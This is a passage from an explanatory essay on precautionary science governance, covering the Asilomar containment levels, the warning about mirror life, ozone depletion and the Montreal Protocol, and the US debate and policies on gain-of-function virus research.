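The conference replaced the moratorium with containment. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives two principles for this, that scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The published statement set out four levels of physical containment, though a few experiments fell outside them. *CRISPR as agent* regards these levels as the meeting's most significant result. Some AI companies later adopted safety levels on a similar pattern.

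| Level | Presumed danger | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well enough understood, and slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking at the bench |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but no reason to expect it to be more harmful | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth |
| Moderate | A significant chance of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, safety cabinets, air pressure lower than outside |
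| High | Possibly severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers and changes of clothing, treatment of air and waste |
| Deferred | Too serious for any available containment | Nobody should do the experiment yet |

The second barrier was biological. Roy Curtiss and others bred strains of *E. coli* that needed a nutrient they should find only in the laboratory, so bacteria that escaped should starve. The two barriers were partly interchangeable, so a scientist using a weaker host could sometimes work with less physical containment.

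Since no experiment had ever hurt anyone, the biologists had to rank experiments by analogy. For example, they put DNA from warm-blooded animals a level above DNA from cold-blooded ones because it seemed more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. They knew this was guesswork, so Singer argued that the levels should start high and come down only when evidence justified it, with a review at least once a year.

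In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biological research, turned the recommendations into guidelines. NIH made them a condition of its grants and at first had each institution sign an agreement to follow them, so a university that broke them could lose its funding. Because the guidelines were not law or formal regulations, laboratories that took no NIH money could legally ignore them.

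Companies followed it anyway, and Grace concludes that they were stricter about it than most universities, because they had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to comply. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told her the recommendations were "not very hard" to follow. It is hard to tell how much the funding condition added, because the moratorium had held without one. But the moratorium had to hold for only seven months, while the guidelines lasted for years.

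### How worried the scientists were

A scientist can ask for a halt without expecting disaster. Berg told Grace in 2015 that the members of his committee had believed "the experiments probably had little or no risk", but that none of them could say the risk was zero. Baltimore remembered a wider range of views at the conference, from people who saw almost no danger to people who thought it very dangerous to continue unchecked.

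Correspondents wrote to the organisers with specific fears about gut bacteria that made toxins or caused cancer. One correspondent, the Stanford biologist Allan Campbell, considered bacteria with new genes for fixing nitrogen. He thought the chance of catastrophe was extremely small, but that disturbing the chemistry of the living world would matter far more than a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

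Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists also tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack raised the first objection, perhaps because his own work was not at stake. He admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if it had been.

Grace wrote her study for MIRI, an institute that researches the dangers of AI and wanted to know whether the familiar story of Asilomar was true. She found that the feared dangers had turned out to be almost non-existent. It is less clear whether the biologists should have known this. Many of Berg's colleagues later said they should have, because microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, but that was not common knowledge in 1975. Watson came to regard the moratorium as a mistake.

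Berg's own view hardly changed. In a March 1977 television interview, recalled in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?*, he said of raising the alarm that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". Thirty years later he conceded that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but said they had no data to go on and that prudence had been sensible. The two statements are consistent, because a precaution can be reasonable when it is taken and still turn out to have been unnecessary.

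According to Grace, whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger depends on the kind of harm. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. If each escape gives people a stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the stomach aches. If a single escape would wreck civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month.

### The tests behind the relaxation

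NIH began to loosen the guidelines in December 1978, partly on evidence about K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. British researchers had fed it to volunteers in 1975 and found that it did not settle in the gut. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease, a field with little presence at Asilomar, met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that added DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic.

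Virologists met at Ascot in England in January 1978 to consider DNA from viruses. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, NIH took up their recommendations in the December revision, which also shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions for an experiment.

The most direct test used the kind of experiment Berg had given up. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH worked under maximum containment to put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened K-12. They then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Mice catch polyoma very easily, but the live bacteria did not infect them. Some purified preparations of the combined DNA did cause infection when injected, though much less readily than the virus itself, and critics argued that this was a new route for disease. The results came out in March 1979 and supported a relaxation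 of the rules that was already under way.

Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace cites, judged that the NIH tests left some core questions about new hazards open. One safeguard was also weaker than people had believed. Church and his colleagues later found that the disabled strains could survive on nutrients released by ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open. The strains would encounter such nutrients in a gut or a sewer.

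Experience settled the matter. In 2004 Berg wrote that hundreds of millions of experiments had been done without a documented hazard to public health. Even 100 million experiments without harm would make a risk above about 3 in 100 million per experiment unlikely, if the experiments were comparable and someone would have noticed any harm. This estimate doesn't cover the deferred class of experiments, because hardly anyone did them. NIH has revised the guidelines dozens of times, and most recombinant DNA work now needs no special permission.

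### Who decided what counted as a risk

Many historians are less impressed by Asilomar than the scientists who attended were. Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had defined the issue as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means". This let them leave out the purposes of the research, the genetic alteration of people and deliberate misuse, and keep the decision among themselves.

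There is good evidence that the scientists wanted to avoid government regulation. Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", and Brenner warned the conference that the government would step in if scientists did nothing. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers would not publish its view at length beside their own. Boyer, who gained as much as anyone from the research, thought the attempt to self-regulate looked self-serving.

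Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Baltimore said the participants felt unqualified to settle ethical questions for everyone else. That is a fair reason not to vote on human genetic engineering, but a weaker reason to have only one bioethicist present. The wish to avoid regulation may have made the rules stricter rather than laxer, since the biologists had to convince outsiders that no law was needed.

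The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight because the Soviet Union, which had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, went on to use recombinant DNA in a secret weapons programme. One working group had called for a treaty against military use of the technique, and after the conference Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the convention covered it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) observe in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Governments were therefore dealing with weapons elsewhere. Cobb thinks that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have improved the discussion if he had been there.

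Critics also say that restraint was easy in 1975 because so little money was involved. The physicist Martin Rees doubts that scientists could reach such an agreement now, in larger fields with fiercer competition. The objection has some merit, but there was already commercial interest in the research. The drug company Eli Lilly sent someone to Asilomar, and Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium.

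At an earlier Asilomar meeting, held in 1973 on the hazards of tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale objected that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes him as saying that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research and then set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules of this kind around Boston made the biotechnology industry possible instead of holding it back. Berg believed that the prospect of profit ended Congress's interest in a ban.

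In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. This time the programme included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made, and the organisers invited many more people from outside biology. Instead of seeking one agreed statement, they let participants draft separate appeals for others to sign. Inviting more outsiders addresses Weiner's complaint, but it also makes a quick, nearly unanimous vote like the one Brenner got in 1975 much harder to imagine.

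### A warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each: left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, which form part of DNA. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once. Scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory.

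Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and some may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The fear is about mirror bacteria, because immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria evolved to recognise ordinary life and might not recognise mirror-image cells. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop them.

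Scientists first raised the possibility in 1992, but for three decades nobody examined it thoroughly. In December 2024, 38 researchers from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, with a long technical report. They wrote that unless compelling evidence showed otherwise, mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created". They also asked for arguments and evidence they might have missed. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

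WHO estimates that the ability to make mirror life is at least a decade away. Ireland (2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. He reports that no group is known to be trying to make it, although public funders in the European Union, the United States and China had paid for such projects, some as recently as 2019.

International bodies responded quickly to the warning. In a brief quoted by United Nations University, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". In March 2026 the board added that progress on the components could lower the cost of creating mirror life and enable more people to attempt it.

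The United States has taken the firmest step so far. On 20 July 2026 it issued a policy that stops federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote adds "creation of mirror organisms" to the research covered (United States Government, 2026). Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

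The policy mainly concerns work on viruses and other pathogens, as do most of the objections to it. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology expects the policy's broad definitions to hinder work against infectious disease. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) found in September that no government had outlawed creating mirror life, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research now. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, notes that some of the scientists who think mirror organisms will become possible are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

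### Two halts compared

Berg's committee had to act within months because the experiments were already under way. Grace looked for signs that anyone at Asilomar had prepared for dangers fifteen years away and found almost none. The mirror life warning may have come that far ahead of the danger. This leaves time for debate, but it also means that scientists have agreed not to do something they cannot yet do, much as space scientists promised in 1958 to keep landers clean before anyone had built one.

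The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 gave up more than mirror life researchers have. They postponed the most exciting experiments in their field, and Watson later complained that he spent a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. Few researchers besides Adamala have had to drop a mirror life project. The WHO sees few benefits in mirror bacteria beyond satisfying curiosity, since chemists could make the useful molecules without them.

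Scientists will have to give up more useful work if the line moves closer to current research. Some would draw it at the mirror ribosome, the reversed version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. Others worry about combining mirror chemistry with efforts to build an ordinary cell from scratch, though both fields have legitimate aims. At a 2026 panel in Geneva, Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over broad frameworks meant to anticipate every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A narrow line is easier to defend, but if it comes too late in the process, a small group may be able to finish the remaining work alone.

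In both cases, funders enforce the rules mainly through their power to withhold money. In 1976 NIH funded nearly every American laboratory that mattered, and the companies it did not fund chose to comply. The 2026 policy does not bind private funders or other governments, and it acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. These limits may not matter while creating mirror life would require a large, conspicuous programme, but they will matter more as the work gets cheaper.

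The two groups also differed on the burden of proof. At Asilomar, scientists let most experiments go ahead behind barriers and relaxed the rules as evidence came in. The 38 authors rejected barriers as a solution, and the later history of Curtiss's weakened bacteria somewhat supports their distrust. But feeding mirror bacteria to mice would require making the bacteria first, so any evidence for lifting the restriction would have to come from theory, single molecules or parts of cells. It would also have to persuade people who had already decided that a full test was too dangerous to run.

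## Ozone: limits on chemicals before the damage was measured

In 1974, biologists could reduce the risk from recombinant DNA by postponing their own experiments. Chemists warned the same year that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, but these chemicals were already widely used in spray cans and refrigerators. To limit CFCs, the chemists had to persuade other people to give up a useful product because of damage that nobody had yet observed.

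Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies between about 15 and 30 kilometres above the ground, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer.

### How a stable gas destroys ozone

CFCs are made of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. They hardly react with anything and barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out of the air. By the mid-1970s chemists could detect them throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts roughly equal to everything industry had ever produced. This was the firmest observation behind the warning. It meant that almost nothing near the ground was destroying the gases, so they would stay in the air until they drifted high enough for something to break them down.

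In 1974 Molina and Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* what would happen to CFCs in the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the ozone. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 200 nanometres splits a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms form an oxygen molecule and release the chlorine, which can then destroy more ozone.

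Sunlight also splits ozone all the time, but the loose oxygen atom usually joins an ordinary oxygen molecule and makes ozone again. Chemists therefore count ozone molecules and loose oxygen atoms together. Only a reaction that lowers the total causes a lasting loss.

| Reaction | Change in ozone plus loose oxygen atoms |
|---|---|
| O2 + light → O + O | +2 |
| O + O2 → O3 | 0 |
| O3 + light → O + O2 | 0 |
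| O + O3 → O2 + O2 | −2 |
| Cl + O3 → ClO + O2 | −1 |
| ClO + O → Cl + O2 | −1 |

The last two reactions have the same effect as the one above them, but the chlorine is not used up and can repeat them. According to a teaching slide from Columbia University, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, so a fairly small quantity of CFCs could matter.

The size of the damage was much harder to work out than the mechanism. Chlorine can leave the cycle temporarily, as when chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, and eventually it leaves for good. If each round carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing a chlorine atom permanently, the atom would destroy 10,000 ozone molecules on average, and doubling that chance would halve the damage from the same amount of CFCs. A forecast of ozone loss therefore depended on the rates of many competing reactions,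 and a new measurement of one rate could change the forecast without casting doubt on the basic chemistry.

### A treaty that followed the ozone hole

Scientists now date the start of ozone layer thinning to the late 1970s. The total amount of ozone has fallen modestly, with much larger losses around the poles each spring. In 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues reported the large Antarctic losses, which soon became known as the ozone hole.

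The reactions in the table do not explain why so much ozone should disappear over one pole in one season. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, explains that a ring of winds around Antarctica, the polar vortex, traps very cold air in which clouds form, and that interacting with the cloud particles allows chlorine and bromine to destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland had identified the right cause, but the most severe damage depended on conditions that their chain of reactions did not include. The bomb designers of 1954 had similarly left the reactions of lithium-7 out of their model.

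The Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985, which 28 parties signed, provided a framework for later cuts in CFC production. The Montreal Protocol, which 46 parties eventually signed, set the limits. Governments agreed on it on 16 September 1987, 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper and two years after the report of the ozone hole. The Protocol is therefore weak evidence that governments will restrict a widely used product on theory alone.

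The hole's contribution is harder to determine. In This Week's Citation Classic (1987), Rowland presented the Vienna Convention as a result of concern about the problem, and his short list of references included two theoretical papers from 1974 as well as Farman's report. He was not a neutral judge of his own research's influence. The rise from 28 signatures to 46 is consistent with alarm about the hole, but governments had also had another two and a half years to negotiate.

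The Protocol still came before the worst of the damage. The largest ozone hole on record formed on 9 September 2000, 13 years after the signing, and ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked at about the same time. Because CFCs are long-lived, the damage kept growing after governments agreed to act. Wildavsky's trial and error works badly for such a hazard, because the mistake takes several decades to correct.

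### Rules that governments could revise

Governments have revised the Protocol in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007, 2016 and 2018. They set different timetables for rich and poor countries, and a common fund helps developing countries comply. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the fund over 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The secretariat's head, Meg Seki, told the same meeting that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

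The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty from chemicals that deplete the ozone layer to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which governments wanted to reduce because they warm the climate.

Scientists can check compliance partly by measuring the air. For HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, they have found a gap between the emissions countries report and the amount in the atmosphere. In the 1960s, neither superpower had a comparable way to check whether the other had sterilised its spacecraft. But the air-monitoring network has few stations in the global South, and the governments that met in November 2026 could not agree on how to run new ones. They also failed to agree on measures to improve licensing and reporting and combat illegal trade.

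The Protocol exempted ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators expected only about 0.5 per cent of this material to escape and its production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study published in Nature Communications in April 2026, which found instead that feedstock use had grown by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent was escaping.

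Those two errors multiply. For every 100 tonnes of feedstock that factories used in 2000, they used 263 in 2024. At the higher leakage rate, about 9.5 tonnes of that would escape, 19 times the half tonne that would have escaped if use had stayed level and the original estimate had been right. At current rates, these emissions could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range 6 to 11), according to the study.

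Governments that can revise a rule may not do so promptly. At their November 2025 meeting, governments adopted 20 decisions but postponed one on feedstocks (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

### The state of the recovery

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continued, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic date is 79 years after governments signed the Protocol. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-destroying chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

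The ozone hole in a single year is little evidence of this trend or of whether the treaty is working, because its size can change sharply from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). At its worst that year, the layer was short of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex. It covered an average of 9.6 million square miles between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States.

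The ozone record also partly addresses the problem that a successful precaution looks needless. Scientists can measure the chemicals separately from the weather and estimate how a given season would have differed with more of them. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, said the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals had still been at their 2000 level. This comparison probably understates the treaty's benefit, because without limits the chemicals might have kept increasing after 2000.

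NOAA's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, and its executive summary is already out, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The assessment may revise the recovery dates given in 2022. It also covers how ozone might respond to stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by adding fine particles to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer lies.

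## Research that makes viruses more dangerous: rules after near misses

Chemists could test their warning about CFCs by measuring the air, but there is no comparable way to test whether experiments that make viruses more dangerous will one day start a pandemic. After fifteen years of argument, US officials are still rewriting the rules for these experiments.

These experiments are a small part of gain-of-function research. Broadly, the term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new property, including work on bacteria that make human insulin, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains. The controversy is about experiments that might make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) spread more easily or cause worse illness.

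The term "gain of function" had little to do with virology until the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, borrowed it for this narrower class of research, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The shifting sands of ‘gain-of-function’ research*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, calls it "a terrible, terrible term" in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024).

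### A fear with some experience behind it

The feared harm is a pandemic that begins when an enhanced virus escapes by accident or somebody releases it. As far as anyone knows, this has never happened, but other viruses have escaped from laboratories. In 2004 workers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, a dangerous coronavirus, in the laboratory. Nine people fell ill before health officials stopped the outbreak, and the mother of one of the workers died.

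The worldwide influenza outbreak of 1977 also probably began with human activity. H1N1 flu had died out in people in 1957, but it reappeared in China in May 1977 and spread, mostly among people too young to have been exposed to it before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, according to *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences*. Flu viruses change constantly as they spread, so the strain had probably spent most of the time since 1950 in a freezer.

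Scientists disagree about how the 1977 H1N1 strain got out. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the outbreak to an accidental release during laboratory work. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall (2015) agree that the outbreak was probably not natural, but think a vaccine trial that went wrong is a more likely cause than a laboratory accident.

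Whether the 1977 influenza outbreak came from a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial matters because opponents of gain-of-function experiments often cite it as a laboratory accident that spread worldwide. Virology Blog's *1977 H1N1 influenza virus is not relevant to the gain of function debate* argues that the case has no bearing on these experiments. That goes too far, since either explanation would mean that people can start a worldwide outbreak by mishandling a stored virus. But a vaccine trial exposes people to a virus on purpose, so it would reveal little about how often viruses escape from a secure laboratory. Also, nobody is thought to have made the 1977 strain more dangerous.

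### The H5N1 papers and a voluntary pause

The present dispute began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier spoke at a conference in Malta about H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than 60 per cent of people known to have caught it. The true death rate may be lower, because doctors miss mild cases. H5N1 hardly spread from person to person, but Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had made a version that could spread between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had separately reached a similar result. Both wanted to identify genetic warning signs that health agencies could look for in wild strains.

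Nobody had fallen ill, and the first argument was about whether to publish the papers. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the NSABB recommended against it because its members feared that the details would help someone make a weapon. By then the US government had already funded the work and the experiments were finished, so withholding the papers was almost the only precaution left.

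In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted about a year. Meanwhile the NSABB reviewed revised versions of the papers and dropped its objection, and both appeared in full that year. The Dutch government had made Fouchier get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad.

Like the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, the flu researchers' pause was voluntary and began before anyone was hurt. But the biologists had agreed on rules at Asilomar, while the flu researchers resumed work in January 2013 without agreeing on any. The US government issued its own rules the following month, Kate Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

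### Three lapses and a halt to funding

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, found that dozens of its staff might have handled live anthrax because colleagues had wrongly believed the samples were dead. In July the agency disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 bird flu and shipped it to a different government laboratory. The same month, officials announced that a worker had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus. Nobody fell ill in any of these cases.

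That October the government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of the NSABB (2016). It later exempted some projects it considered important for public health.

None of the three lapses occurred in a gain-of-function experiment. They were evidence of how carefully people work in well-funded laboratories, and officials had to judge how far that evidence applied to the few laboratories that enhance viruses, which use stricter containment. It was reasonable to apply it, since a mislabelled sample can cause an accident despite good equipment, but the inference was uncertain because a laboratory with fewer staff and projects may make fewer such mistakes.

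In experiments, people who learn of a near miss often become bolder. Officials in 2014 instead became more cautious, perhaps because they heard of three lapses within weeks and did not run the laboratories themselves. It also helped that critics, in two years of arguing about H5N1, had already explained what a lapse might do.

### What the commissioned study could measure

During the pause, NIH commissioned an ethical analysis and, separately, a study of risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, according to a draft report by an NSABB (2016) working group. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the board that the study took eight months and had three parts: a numerical calculation of the risk of accidents, a partly numerical rating of the risk of theft and misuse, and an assessment of the benefits.

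Gryphon mainly compared modified viruses with the unmodified ones that laboratories already handle. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified formula:

expected deaths per year = a × s × d

The expected number of deaths each year is the number of infections that escape from the laboratory, multiplied by the chance that a given one spreads widely and by the number of deaths if it does. Suppose that a modification triples the chance of wide spread and doubles the number of deaths. Expected deaths then rise sixfold however many infections escape, provided that people handle the original and modified viruses equally carefully. The comparison therefore doesn't require an estimate of the number of escapes, which is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate.

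It also leaves out how many deaths the unmodified virus causes on average, which a government needs to know. A sixfold increase adds five thousand deaths a year if the average is a thousand a year, but the total is still very low if the average is one death in a thousand years.

Gryphon found that making a coronavirus spread more easily, or enabling a seasonal flu virus to evade existing immunity, could greatly increase the chance that an accident would start a pandemic. Many other modifications made little difference. Some of the research also had benefits that were hard to get in other ways, such as flu strains that grow well enough to mass-produce vaccine.

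The study's estimates of human error were its weakest part. Few laboratories had published data on how often their staff make mistakes, so Gryphon borrowed rates from other industries, where people do different tasks under different pressures. Outside experts also had little time to check the study. The physicist and biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, complained that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and he commented only on the chapter on accidents.

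In May 2016 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely experiments likely to produce a virus that was both highly transmissible and highly dangerous to people.

### Two estimates, millions of times apart

Scientists had already published estimates of the absolute risk that differed enormously. In the journal *mBio* in 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used US records of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, a rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection with an enhanced flu virus would spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year.

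Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015 that these rates did not apply to his laboratory, because the infections had occurred in many kinds of laboratories and mostly involved bacteria. His laboratory had extra barriers and specially trained staff, and he expected vaccination, drugs and quarantine to stop an infected worker from passing the virus on.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
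| Basis | Record of US high-containment laboratories | Safeguards of one laboratory in Rotterdam |
| Chance of a laboratory infection per year | About 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Chance of a pandemic per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates in the last row differ by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million, depending on whether they rely on the past record of other laboratories or the design of this one. Fouchier's criticism of using the record has some merit. Four infections are a small sample, consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.5 per cent, and a specially equipped laboratory should do better than the average.

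But his figure depends on each safeguard working almost independently of the others. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure, for example, will neither take the drugs nor go into quarantine. His laboratory's record could not support such a small number either, because ten years without an infection would only be evidence that the annual risk is below about 26 per cent. As Ord and colleagues argued about colliders, a small chance that the reasoning is badly wrong can matter far more than the calculated risk.

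Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is therefore the more useful starting point, though it may well be too high for the best laboratories. It implies that ten laboratories working for ten years would have a chance of between about 1 per cent and nearly 10 per cent of starting a pandemic.

### Is the research worth the risk?

Defenders of the research say it helps people prepare for pandemics that may arise naturally. A health agency that finds a new bird flu strain wants to know whether the strain is close to spreading among people, and experiments can show which genetic changes make that more likely. Schultz-Cherry, Webby and colleagues (2014), many of them from laboratories that advise the World Health Organization on flu, argued in *Influenza Gain-of-Function Experiments* that such work helps in choosing viruses for vaccines. If that makes a good vaccine available even a few weeks earlier in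 a severe pandemic, it could save many lives.

Critics reply that the knowledge has been hard to use. A genetic change that helps one strain may do nothing in another, and a strain may become dangerous by a route nobody has studied. Health agencies often receive samples from farms and markets too late to act on them. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* that the expected benefits "have yet to materialize" while the risks remained. Some opponents think safer methods, such as studying parts of a virus that cannot reproduce, would answer most of the same questions.

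In a November 2014 comment included in NIH's *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments* (2022), Imperiale and Casadevall described the disagreement as one about practical value. The two sides are also comparing different things. The benefits come from many small contributions to surveillance and vaccines that are hard to trace to a single experiment, whereas the harm would come from one event that most laboratories will never cause. Careful people can disagree about whether an experiment was worth doing, even after it has gone well.

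The argument against pathogen research is strongest for the few experiments that would create a virus able to spread widely and kill many people, because a mistake would harm people who had no say in the work. It is much weaker for most other pathogen research. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in facilities and training so that scientists can do the research safely, instead of risking a ban on work that helps to detect, prevent and treat disease.

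### From review to prohibition

After the funding pause ended in December 2017, a panel in the US health department had to review any project likely to create an enhanced virus with pandemic potential before NIH could fund it. The panel reviewed only a few projects in its first years. People disagreed about whether this was because such work was rare or because officials were not sending it for review.

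The government replaced that system in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), officials were responding to the COVID-19 pandemic and to concern about US-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses only distantly related to the virus that caused it. The origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that some people suspect a laboratory and others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

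The 2024 policy was close to a compromise. It required special review of more studies than the old rules had, but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch, a critic of the old rules, gave it an A minus but objected that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Gronvall, who had often warned against impeding useful research, was also largely positive.

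The 2024 policy was due to start on 6 May 2025 but never took effect. Institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and replace the policy within 120 days. In the order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the previous administration of recklessness. Some researchers welcomed stricter rules, but several experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop low-risk studies with large benefits, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

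The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. In the meantime, 40 projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

Under the new policy, the United States Government will not fund research that has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. These include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and bringing back an extinct one. Research that "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes goes to a single independent review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. The applicant has to show how the project will avoid the prohibited result. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director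 called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research.

Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to send research institutions guidance on oversight. Further requirements were due by mid-January 2027. In mid-November, NIH was still holding up the projects it had identified until it set its own requirements, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026).

### Why no settled norm followed

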